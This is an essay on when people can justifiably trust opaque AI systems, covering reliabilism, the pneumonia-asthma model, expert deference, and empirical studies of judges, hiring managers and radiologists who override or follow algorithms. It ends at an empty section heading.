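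Durán and Formanek avoid this conclusion by adapting reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. Alvin Goldman, who developed the theory, compared such a process to a reliable espresso machine. If today's good cup came from a reliable machine, and not from a bad one by luck, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too.

Plain reliabilism does not require a believer to show that the process behind her belief is reliable. Durán and Formanek think this cannot account for the trouble scientists take over testing, so their view, computational reliabilism, adds a requirement. A researcher need not follow the steps of a simulation, but if she says that a test shows it to be reliable, she must have reasons for trusting the test. Those reasons may depend on other methods that also need defending, and Durán and Formanek admit that they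 cannot say where the need for justification ends.

Durán and Formanek list four grounds for calling a computation reliable. The first is verification and validation, in which developers check that the program solves its equations correctly and compare its output with measurements of the real world. The second is robustness analysis, which tests whether quite different models of the same thing agree. In their example, researchers simulated a flu-like epidemic in Italy twice, once by following individual people and once by moving whole groups between regions. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although the share of people infected was 5% to 10% larger in the second. The third ground is a history of successes and failures with the techniques involved, and the fourth is expert judgement. Durán and Formanek consider expert judgement weak by itself, but give it more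 weight in fields such as climate science, where data for validation are scarce.

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) applies the view to medicine. It argues that if a program that calculates chemotherapy doses has proved reliable, medical staff are justified in believing that a given dose is right without knowing how the program calculated it. It also argues that explanations cannot replace reliability. Suppose one program classifies a mole as cancerous from its size, shape and colour, and a second program produces a picture of how the first did so. The doctor has no reason to believe the picture unless she knows that the second program represents the first correctly, and the second program is opaque too.

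In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London compared black-box AI to drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled explanation of why it helps. Medical theories about how treatments work have often turned out to be wrong, so London prefers a careful trial to a plausible mechanism.

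Later versions of the view cover more kinds of evidence. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends it to machine learning and draws evidence of reliability from performance metrics, formal methods, experts' skills and the habits of research communities. He also includes how people use and maintain an algorithm, so a good test result at launch is not enough. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) adds complementarity, in which a person and a system together do better than either would alone. It treats reliability as a defeasible reason to use an output, one that further evidence can overturn.

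### What a good test can miss

Opponents of this view doubt that a user can tell from the outside whether a system's reliability will last. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine a system that judges how serious a patient's cancer is. Many patients live near a toxic factory, and when one of their scans is ambiguous, the system uses their zip code to diagnose a serious cancer, usually correctly. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the system keeps diagnosing serious cancers there. Surgeons now remove tumours that would never have caused harm, and the mistake is hard to notice because patients who didn't need the operation recover just like those who did.

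This is a case of distribution shift, and opacity makes it worse. A doctor who could see that the system used the zip code might ask why, and then remember that the factory had closed. Véliz and colleagues conclude that only randomised trials, and not the grounds of computational reliabilism, could expose the overtreatment. That conclusion seems too strong, since a reliabilist could demand a trial as part of validation. But it would have to be a new trial, and the hospital would need a reason to run one.

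Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, agrees with Durán and Jongsma that explanations of an opaque model can misrepresent it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she points out that if an explanation matched the model in every case, we could throw away the model and use the explanation. She proposes building models that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules. Durán and Jongsma's argument about the second program does not apply to this proposal, because a readable model doesn't need a second program.

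Some object that insisting on readable models might defeat the purpose of using AI. Whether it does depends on the task. Rudin's evidence is strongest for data made up of meaningful facts, such as a person's age or criminal record. In one of her examples, a few rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts. This result does not show that a few rules would be enough to interpret an X-ray.

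"Transparency" also has several meanings, three of which the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020). Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm as a whole, and structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries it out. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with a particular machine and particular data. If one of the alarm's data feeds failed last night, the nurse needs to know about that run, and she couldn't learn about the failure from the algorithm alone. A message that the latest blood results are missing would be enough.

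von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, argues that transparency is a necessary condition for trust. He also thinks that present methods of opening up opaque models do little for most observers, so he recommends building trust in the wider system of people and institutions around the AI. In practice this would leave the nurse roughly where the reliabilists leave her, depending on other people's work.

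The reliabilists have moved somewhat closer to their critics. Durán and Jongsma add transparency to their grounds of reliability and call it necessary, though not sufficient. Véliz and colleagues point out that this is hard to reconcile with Durán and Jongsma's claim that computational reliabilism does not require transparency. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma say that one of the main worries their commentators shared was the use of computational reliabilism as an alternative to transparency.

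### The pneumonia model

In the 1990s, researchers on an American health-care project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Rich Caruana, who worked on the project, describes it with colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The most accurate models were neural networks, which combine a patient's data through many learned weights that are hard to interpret. The best network had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which uses a simple weighted sum.

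Another model in the project learned rules that people could read, including one that asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that these patients died less often than others. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld from asthmatic patients the treatment that produced the pattern.

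The network had learned from the same kind of records, so it had probably picked up the same pattern. The researchers could have found a way to correct it for asthma. But they were worried because they had discovered the problem only through a different model that happened to be readable, and nobody could say what else the network had learned. They decided the network was too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression, despite its lower accuracy.

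Durán and Formanek's grounds of reliability would have given mixed results here. The network would have done well in validation on further patients from the same hospitals, because those with asthma had been treated intensively too. Robustness analysis could have made matters worse, because different models trained on the same records would tend to show asthma as protective, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation. Expert judgement did catch the mistake, but the experts needed a readable rule to do so.

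A reliabilist can reply that the network was reliable at predicting who would die under the usual care. Nobody had shown that it could identify patients who would be safe at home, and showing that would take a trial, as it does for a drug. Testers could also have given the network two records that differed only in asthma and compared the scores, without knowing how it worked. But a trial might have harmed asthmatic patients before anyone noticed the fault, and comparing records would have revealed it only if someone had thought to check asthma. The doctors found the mistake without looking for it because they could read the rules.

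Reading the rules worked because the readers already knew about asthma. If a rule had linked survival to a blood protein they had never studied, they could have read it without noticing anything wrong. They might also have mistaken a surprising but true rule for an error and changed it.

Caruana and colleagues later returned to the pneumonia data with a new kind of readable model. It gives each characteristic, and some pairs of characteristics, a separate curve that a doctor can inspect and edit. Its AUROC was also about 0.86, so on these data readability no longer reduced accuracy. Caruana has since described other patterns of the same kind in talks, such as a lower predicted risk for patients with heart disease, confirming the researchers' suspicion that asthma was not the only problem.

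### Aspirin

The history of aspirin is a harder case for the critics. The drug went on sale in 1899, and John Vane worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain and inflammation. Almost a decade later, around 1980, studies linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from infections such as flu or chickenpox. Knowing how aspirin worked had not revealed this danger. Researchers found the link by comparing children who had the syndrome with children who did not, and doctors now avoid giving aspirin to most children as a result.

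The story also shows how long a failure mode can go undiscovered in a product with an excellent reputation. Aspirin had been on sale for about eighty years, and millions of people had taken it safely.

Véliz and colleagues add two differences between aspirin and algorithms. Aspirin works the same way year after year, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. People also decide how an algorithm works, whereas how aspirin works is a fact of nature. The first difference disappears if the developer stops updating the model, although the patients may still change. The second gives designers a responsibility that chemists did not have, because the designer of a risk score can often choose a readable model, and nobody could have chosen a readable version of aspirin.

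The reliability of algorithms may also vary more than that of drugs from one hospital to another. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. They take this as a reason to keep medical experts at the centre of decisions.

In both the pneumonia and aspirin cases, people needed to know where the model or the drug would fail. Understanding how it worked was one way to find out, but this helped only with the pneumonia model.

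### Two systems with the same accuracy

Suppose two systems each make 50 errors in 1,000 cases. An undetected error counts as a loss of 10, and checking a case counts as a loss of 1 and always reveals any error. The first system makes all its errors among 100 cases that users can recognise in advance, such as patients with a particular condition. Nothing distinguishes the cases that the second system gets wrong.

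| What the user does | Cost when failures are recognisable | Cost when they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Checks nothing | 500 | 500 |
| Checks every case | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Checks 100 cases | 100 | 550 on average |

With the first system, the user checks the 100 suspect cases and finds every error, so the total cost is 100. With the second, she can only choose cases at random. If she checks 100, she will find about 5 errors and miss about 45, for a total cost of about 550 (100 for the checks and 450 for the missed errors). She does better to check nothing, which costs 500.

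In general, a case is worth checking if the probability of an error, multiplied by its cost, is greater than the cost of the check. With these costs, that means a probability above 10%. In the second system, every case has a 5% chance of being wrong, so none is worth checking. In the first, half of the 100 suspect cases are wrong and none of the other 900 are. So although the two systems are equally accurate, users should rely on them differently. A user of the first system should check the 100 suspect cases and follow the system in the rest. Knowing which cases are suspect saves her 400.

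If an error costs 30 instead of 10, the best policy for the second system is to check every case, at a cost of 1,000, so the system saves the user no checking. The first system still costs only 100. A good average score by itself therefore becomes less useful as errors become more serious.

The user of the first system needs a list of the conditions in which it fails, not an account of how it works, and testers could compile that list entirely from its results. A small decision tree may be perfectly readable, but its errors may depend on facts that nobody recorded. Reading the tree would then not help her identify the patients it gets wrong.

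The list has to be right, though. If the 100 suspect cases contain only 30 of the 50 errors, checking them costs 100 and the remaining 20 errors cost 200, for a total of 300. A change in the patients or the data can make the list miss errors without the user knowing, and having a list may make her less watchful. The critics' argument is strongest here, because someone who understands the system may be able to predict a failure that has not happened yet, whereas testers can list only the failures they have seen.

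Not knowing how the alarm works therefore gives the nurse less reason to doubt it than not knowing when it fails. If her hospital can tell her which patients the alarm tends to get wrong, and has good evidence that it is reliable for the others, she has little reason to ignore it just because the algorithm is opaque. If nobody can tell her, a good overall score may justify following the alarm when a mistake would do little harm, but she can reasonably ask for more evidence before relying on it when a patient's life is at risk.

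### Doubts that accuracy does not answer

Users who know exactly how reliable a system is may still reasonably disagree about how to act on its predictions. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in premature babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once to be safe. Others would think it safer to wait for the first symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and some of the babies would never develop sepsis. Both groups can believe the prediction, so Durán and Jongsma say that reliability justifies believing a result but does not by itself justify acting on it.

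Véliz and colleagues reply that systems often mix the two. An algorithm that recommends a course of chemotherapy may have a built-in judgement about how much pain a longer life is worth. If the algorithm is opaque, the patient and her doctor are unlikely to find out whether she shares that judgement.

Some doubts concern the organisation that uses the system. Paaßen and colleagues give the example of an insurer that has a reason to overestimate its customers' risks. They use the term "healthy distrust" for a careful or negative attitude towards a particular use of AI in its social setting. The attitude is partly reasoned and partly a feeling that something is not right. Because it is directed at the use as well as the system, certifying the system cannot remove it.

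Paaßen and colleagues argue, following Wittgenstein, that nobody can doubt everything at once, so every doubt relies on something else. A doctor who doubts an AI diagnosis relies on her experience of the disease. A computer scientist with no medical training might doubt the same diagnosis because she has noticed artefacts in the image. They would judge whether distrust is healthy by asking what it relies on, which must have some connection with what the system does or is supposed to do.

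When a system works badly for Black users, white users may never notice that they are trusting it to have learned from suitable data. The people it keeps failing discover the problem through experience, without any technical knowledge, but each sees only a small part of the pattern. They may also have no choice about using it, for instance when applying for welfare.

Paaßen and colleagues consider the objection that healthy distrust will delay useful systems. They answer that past discrimination, surveillance and data theft justify taking time to discuss new uses. This is a good reason for general caution, but it gives little help in judging whether a particular system deserves distrust.

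Paaßen and colleagues' definition is also broader than reasonable distrust, since it includes hesitation that comes before any reasons. An experienced nurse's unease may be a response to real signs, but a similar feeling could come from prejudice or a dislike of computers. Asking what the feeling is based on helps distinguish these cases. They also cite the psychologist Ruth Mayo, who calls a distrustful mindset a "double-edged sword" because it makes people less likely to believe false information but more likely to reject true information.

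### Recommendations with no right answer to check

The alarm's predictions can be compared with what happens to the patients. But people also ask language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for advice that no later event will prove right or wrong. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) proposes assessing such advice by testing how far it holds when the question changes.

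Suppose someone asks whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students, and the model recommends a laptop. Vardi and Sedoc say this advice has no warrant if it isn't supported even for the question as asked. It has conditional warrant if it holds for college students in general but not for some narrower group, such as art students. It has basic warrant if it holds for all reasonable narrower groups but not for a broader or neighbouring one, such as high-school students, and strong warrant if it holds for those too. Vardi and Sedoc deliberately leave "supported" and "reasonable" undefined.

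They estimate the category by questioning the model. They repeat the original question ten times, then reword it, for example by swapping the two options or asking which is worse. Then they ask narrower questions, and finally broader and neighbouring ones. If the model's preference changes when they repeat or reword the question, the advice gets no warrant. The warrant is conditional if the preference first changes on a narrower question, and basic if it first changes on a broader or neighbouring one.

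Researchers tested seven language models on 100 everyday and professional questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's advice got no warrant on 25 of them, and the advice of Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, got none on 81. The models' stated confidence was sometimes unreliable. Two models put their confidence at 100% when asked whether a musician does better to sell 100 tickets for a venue with 100 seats or 750 for one with 1,000, but both changed their preference when the researchers repeated or reworded the question.

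Vardi and Sedoc had no right answers to compare against, so they looked for indirect evidence that the categories are meaningful. About 21 people answered each question, and for six of the seven models, they tended to agree with one another more when the advice had stronger warrant, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.59. On another 40 questions, whose categories the researchers and outside experts had settled beforehand, the method matched those categories 30% to 60% of the time, depending on the model.

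Agreement among people is a poor proxy for truth. People split almost evenly on the factual question of whether an electric car or a train uses less energy per person. A model can also be consistently wrong. The pneumonia network would presumably have rated asthma as protective however often anyone asked. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model could receive strong warrant for everything it recommends, and that a limited number of questions will miss some weaknesses.

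"Warrant" here does not mean that the system's trustworthiness causes the user's trust. The test is more useful when a model fails it. If the advice changes when the two options swap places, the user has no reason to follow it. If the advice changes only for art students, the user has learned something like a failure mode and knows what to ask before buying the laptop. Vardi and Sedoc say that the result should be one consideration among others, and that it might be enough for a low-stakes, reversible decision but not for a serious one.

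### What the law requires

In the United States, software that gives health professionals recommendations can be sold either as a regulated medical device or, if it meets several conditions in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, without being regulated as one. One condition is that professionals can independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software when they treat a patient. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance advises developers to describe the software's inputs, its logic and the evidence behind it in plain language, and to point out missing or unusual data.

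The FDA revised this guidance in January 2026. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, which still include independent review.

Opaque software is still legal, but if professionals cannot review the basis for its recommendations, the FDA can regulate it as a device and may require the maker to show that it is safe and effective. A regulator then examines the evidence when the doctor cannot examine the reasons, which resembles the division between extrinsic and intrinsic trust. The regulator's examination can be limited, since many devices reach the market after their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to existing ones. The 2022 version of the guidance gave software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis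 and sounds an alarm as an example of a device. A nurse responding to such an alarm has little time to review the software's reasoning.

The European Union's AI Act covers both how a system works and how it fails, but is more specific about failures. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the system's tested accuracy, any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it and, where appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups. Information that helps to explain an output is required only "where applicable". Article 14 requires that the people who oversee such a system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override the output, and stop the system.

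Neither article applies yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in areas the Act lists, including credit scoring and health insurance pricing, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by EU product-safety laws. The original Act put many medical devices in the second group.

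## When to follow the system against one's own judgement

The AI Act requires that people be able to override a high-risk system, but it leaves them to decide when to do so. Suppose the nurse's hospital has tested the alarm properly and found that, on average, it predicts sepsis better than she does. The alarm puts a patient's risk at 10%, but she thinks it is much higher. Should she change her mind?

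### Taking the system's probability as one's own

The simplest answer is that she should believe 10%. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, describes someone who defers completely to a weather forecaster. If the forecaster's probability of rain is 60%, so is his. For any probability x,

P(rain, given that the forecaster's probability is x) = x.

If a system is well calibrated, and its output is all the user knows about a case, this principle gives the right answer.

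Someone who defers like this depends on both the forecaster's information and her judgement, and either can be inadequate. If she is drunk, he should doubt her judgement. If he has secretly been seeding the clouds to make it rain, her judgement may be perfect, but he knows something important that she doesn't. Her 5% is then too low for him to adopt, though he shouldn't ignore her either. Elga says he should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding. In symbols, if X is his extra information and P′ is her probability function, his probability of rain should be P′(rain, given X).

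A system that has malfunctioned is like a drunk forecaster. Elga would not believe a forecaster who was confident that it would rain eggplants, and a nurse should not believe a risk of 0% for a patient who is plainly in shock. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, faced a less obvious malfunction when a technical fault corrupted some of their risk scores.

However, disagreement alone is weak evidence of a fault. Elga points out that it would be absurd to decide you are better than an adviser by counting your disagreements and assuming she made most of the mistakes. If the nurse and the alarm have the same facts about the patient, and nothing suggests that the alarm is broken, its better record is a reason for the nurse to move her estimate most of the way towards the alarm's 10%.

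### Letting the system decide

Another way to defer to an expert is to let her make your decisions. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) say that you "value" an expert if, for any decision, you would expect to do at least as well by using her probabilities as by choosing for yourself. They compare this to giving her power of attorney.

They prove that this preference is equivalent to a condition on beliefs. If you learned only that the expert's estimate of tomorrow's rainfall was at least 5 millimetres, your own estimate would then have to be at least 5 millimetres too. The same must hold for every other quantity and every other number. If it fails anywhere, there is some decision you would rather make yourself. They also prove that you value an expert exactly when you expect her estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy,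 provided that many measures count as reasonable.

Deferring to an expert need not mean copying all their probabilities, because experts may be unsure of their own expertise. Suppose you learn that Ann is the best-informed person in the room, while Ann thinks there is only a 70% chance that she is. You know something she doesn't, so you cannot copy all her opinions, but you might still be happy to let her decide everything for you.

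A sepsis alarm does not assess its own expertise, but a similar gap arises when someone defers on only one question, as most people do. In a case adapted from Dorst and colleagues, half of 400 patients will develop sepsis. A system gives 100 of them a risk of 100%, and all of them develop it. It gives 200 a risk of 60%, and half do. It gives the other 100 a risk of 0%, and none do. The system overstates the risk in the middle group, so a nurse who knows its record should treat its 60% as 50%.

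Suppose antibiotics do 9 units of good to a patient who will develop sepsis and 11 units of harm to one who won't, so they are worth giving when the risk is above 55%. If the nurse knows only that half of the patients will fall ill, she will treat nobody, for a net gain of 0. If she lets the system decide, 300 patients will get antibiotics, for a net gain of 700. Whatever the benefits and harms, letting the system decide does at least as well as relying only on the overall rate. But if she corrects the system's 60% estimate to 50%, she will treat only the first 100 patients, for a net gain of 900.

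*Local Trust*, an essay on the same idea, describes a forecaster whose forecast of 75% should lead a listener to believe 70%. The listener would rather use her probabilities than his own first guess, but he does best by combining the two. So a user may still have something to add to a system that beats him on average.

### The broken leg

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a person knowing something relevant that a formula leaves out. A formula predicts that a professor will probably go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should disregard the prediction, however good the formula's record, because the formula doesn't account for broken legs.

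Elga's weather-watcher could tell the forecaster about the clouds and ask for a new forecast. The nurse usually can't add a new fact to an alarm's calculation, so she has to work out for herself how much that fact should change the alarm's probability.

Suppose she notices that her patient's skin has turned blotchy, which nobody on her ward enters in the record. Among patients with a 10% score, blotchy skin is 20 times as common in those who go on to develop sepsis as in those who don't. This number is called the likelihood ratio. She converts the 10% to odds of 1 to 9 and multiplies by 20. The new odds are 20 to 9, a probability of 20/29, or about 69%.

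Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 1,000 patients with a 10% score, 100 will develop sepsis and 900 won't. If 40 of the 100 (40%) and 18 of the 900 (2%, a twentieth of that rate) have blotchy skin, then 40 of the 58 patients with blotchy skin, or 69%, will develop sepsis. The nurse should override the alarm, even though she will be wrong about 31% of the time.

### Counting the same fact twice

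Now suppose a colleague entered the blotchy skin in the record an hour ago, and the alarm used it. The 10% risk then already includes the sign, which raised it from about 0.6%, or odds of 1 to 180. If the nurse multiplies the odds by 20 again, she will get 69%, but the risk is still 10%. Of every 100 patients she treats on this reasoning, 90 will not develop sepsis.

Often the system has used something related to the fact but not the fact itself. Blotchy skin tends to go with low blood pressure, which the alarm does use. The sign might be 20 times as common in septic patients overall, but only three times as common in septic patients as in others with the same score. The odds of sepsis would then rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a risk of 25%. The nurse needs the second ratio, which few hospitals could give her.

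The further the system's probability is from the point at which the user would act differently, the stronger a fact has to be to change her decision. If she would act at 50%, the fact needs a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 when the score is 40%, but 9 when it is 10% and 99 when it is 1%. A vague bad feeling may be enough in the first case, but the last requires something as decisive as a broken leg.

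Facts that strong are also uncommon. If a sign is 20 times as common in patients who will fall ill as in those who won't, at most 5% of those who won't can have it. Among 1,000 patients with a 10% score, at most 145 would have the sign (all 100 who will fall ill and 45 of the other 900). A nurse who thinks she sees evidence this strong in a third of these patients must be overrating it.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

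Economists have studied whether people override systems because they know something the system doesn't or because they are mistaken. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) followed 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms adopted an online test of skills and personality that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked.

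Turnover was expensive for these firms because they paid for weeks of training and the median worker left after 99 days. The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it. The test lengthened the average stay by about 25%. Among workers who had already left, greens had stayed 12 days longer than yellows, and yellows 18 days longer than reds. The real differences between applicants may have been larger, because managers who hired a yellow or red applicant may have picked an unusually good one.

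The researchers then looked at 91,000 hires that 445 managers made after the test was introduced. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant and left a green one unhired, or hired a red one over a yellow or green. To be fair to managers with few green applicants, they divided the number of exceptions by the largest number possible with the same applicants and vacancies. This exception rate averaged 22%.

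Managers who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner, even compared with those hired by other managers at the same location. If managers had made exceptions only when an interview revealed something useful, those who made more of them should have hired better workers. The managers also didn't seem to be trading long service for faster work, since output per hour, which the researchers had for about a quarter of the workers, was no higher when managers made more exceptions.

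The data do not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases in which every green applicant turned the job down. Hoffman and colleagues also compared managers who chose for themselves how many exceptions to make, rather than assigning policies at random. They used several checks to limit these problems. Given their result, a manager could still have made some good exceptions, based on real information, along with more bad ones.

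### Bail judges

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, looked more closely at individual decision-makers. They analysed 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic American city between 2016 and 2020. In deciding whether to release defendants before trial, the judges were legally required to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. An algorithm scored that risk from facts such as age and criminal history, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

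A judge who releases more defendants will see more of them misbehave, even if she is excellent at telling who is dangerous. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if she had released the 80% with the lowest scores.

The judge had detained some of those 80%, so nobody could observe how they would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random among defendants arrested at the same time and place, so the judges saw similar groups of people. The outcomes for a judge who released nearly everyone with a low score therefore showed roughly how low-scoring defendants behave when all of them are released. The researchers estimated the missing rates by extrapolating from the more lenient judges.

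On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The researchers estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better to choose their overrides by tossing a coin. The other 10%, or about six judges, beat the algorithm.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges, and in similar cases. They had spent a similar number of years on the bench, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups used the facts available to the algorithm in much the same way.

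The better and weaker judges seem to have differed in how they used details in each defendant's report that the algorithm ignored, such as a description of the charges, where the defendant lived and any warning from a pretrial officer. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the officers' warnings, which predict more. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, with no detectable benefit. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money when deciding whether to set bail, while the weaker ones put more on demographic factors such as race.

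Angelova and colleagues call this evidence about the judges' reasoning suggestive. Their estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the six good judges reliably. The researchers also measure new crime by arrests, which depend partly on whom the police choose to stop. But they got similar results when they counted only missed court dates, so arrests alone cannot explain the finding.

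### Radiologists with an AI system

Managers and judges chose when to override the system, but an experiment can compare the same professional's decisions with and without its advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to diagnose real past cases from chest X-rays. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, and sometimes also saw an AI system's probabilities for each condition, the patient's clinical history, or both. The system had been trained on about 250,000 X-rays but had no access to the histories.

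On average, the system's advice made no difference to the radiologists' accuracy, even though the system was more accurate than 78% of them. The clinical history did improve their diagnoses, so they had useful information that the system lacked.

The radiologists took the system's advice into account, since their probabilities moved towards its own. The advice helped when the system was very confident and did harm when it was uncertain. It also improved the judgements of radiologists who were unsure and worsened those of radiologists who were confident. The benefits and harms roughly cancelled out.

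Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the system's predictions too little weight compared with their own opinions, which resembles algorithm aversion. They also treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same X-ray, and so counted the same evidence twice. Only the second mistake could by itself have made them worse than they were without the system, since good advice still helps somewhat even when underweighted.

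Suppose a condition has a 10% probability before anyone looks at the image. A radiologist sees a shadow with a likelihood ratio of 6, which raises the probability to 40%. The system responds to the same shadow and also gives 40%. If she treats its answer as independent evidence, she multiplies the odds by 6 again and reaches 80%. The right answer is still 40%, because both estimates rest on the same shadow. The radiologists made a milder version of this mistake, because they also gave the system too little weight.

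Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as their standard. A system that learned to read X-rays as these specialists do would score well even where all of them were wrong. The AI system also dates from 2019, and newer ones may be more accurate, but if they read the same image as the radiologist, the temptation to count that evidence twice would remain.

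### Whether people and systems do better together

A person with a good system can do worse than the system alone, even though she could always copy its answers. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 paper by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 106 experiments and found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to gain where people alone beat the AI and to lose where the AI alone beat people. It also did worse on tasks that involved making a decision than on those that involved creating something.

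A likely reason is that people who are better at a task are also better at noticing when advice about it is wrong. If so, people are worst at choosing when to override the system on the tasks where they could gain most from its advice. The systems in these experiments are several years old, and better ones would probably make this true of more tasks.

The radiology experiment supports the same conclusion with a larger group of professionals. Agarwal and colleagues worked out who should diagnose each case, based on accuracy and the cost of the radiologists' time. For most patients the best choice was either the radiologist alone or the system alone, and only rarely a radiologist who could see the system's prediction. If the radiologists had combined the information correctly, giving them the prediction would have been best in many more cases.

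*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that directly measured how well people choose between good and bad advice, and 20 of them tested novices rather than professionals. A novice who has no information beyond what the system uses has little to gain from overriding a better system, so these experiments cannot show how much an expert might add.

### Why some overrides help

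The successful bail judges and the radiologists with clinical histories had useful information that the system did not use. But extra information was not enough for the weaker judges, who saw the same kind of reports as the better ones, or for the hiring managers, who could interview the applicants. The information has to predict the outcome, and the user has to know roughly how well it predicts.

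People normally learn which hunches to trust from feedback, but many get very little. A judge who wrongly detains a defendant never finds out, because the defendant has no chance to stay out of trouble. A manager never sees how the green applicant he rejected would have done. In the hiring study, the managers who chose workers were also unlikely to supervise them day to day. These gaps would make it hard for anyone to learn which hunches are reliable, though none of these studies tested whether better feedback would have improved the overrides.

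The nurse gets more feedback, but she can easily misread it. If 16% of alarms on her ward are correct, then 84% of the alarms she dismisses will be false even if she picks them at random. If she dismissed ten at random, she would have about a one in six chance of missing no cases of sepsis. To find out whether her judgement is better than chance, her hospital would have to compare the alarms she dismisses with those she acts on. If it is, sepsis should be clearly rarer among the patients whose alarms she dismissed.

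Pressure to decide carefully does not ensure that people follow a system at the right times. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases in which bail judges did and did not receive a recommendation. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Her results are consistent with recommendations changing the consequences judges risk when they make a decision, perhaps because judges can cite the recommendation if a released defendant commits a crime.

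A user also has to know what the system has already taken into account, or she cannot tell a broken leg from a fact she is counting twice. A list of inputs helps but may not be enough. If the alarm uses blood pressure but the last reading is four hours old, a new reading is fresh evidence. A worry that the doctor has already written down adds nothing new if the alarm uses doctors' notes. Even knowing the inputs does not guarantee good overrides, since the bail judges had training in how the scores worked and could look up every factor.

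When a system is better than its user on average, she should normally follow it, even when she would have decided differently. To override it, she needs a reason to think it has malfunctioned, or a fact it has not used that is strong enough to change the decision. Angelova and colleagues conclude that most judges might do better to follow the algorithm strictly, while the most skilled should keep their discretion. This advice is hard for an individual judge to apply, because those who do worse than the algorithm presumably also believed they had good reasons to override it.

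The nurse doesn't need to be able to name the fact that worried her, but she can usually say where she was when she began to worry. If she was at the bedside, she may have noticed something the alarm does not measure, and she should examine the patient again. If she was at the desk reading his chart, the alarm has probably already used whatever worried her.

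## Why people do not use or believe accurate systems

The bail judges and hiring managers overruled a system because they thought they knew better about a particular case. People also leave accurate systems unused for reasons that have little to do with the particular case. They may have seen the system make mistakes, or believe that it cannot allow for what makes them unusual. They may be too busy to look at it, or its alarms may nearly always be false. If nurses dismiss most sepsis alarms, the hospital's records look the same whatever the reason, but only some of these reasons involve a mistake by the nurses.

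### Seeing a system make mistakes

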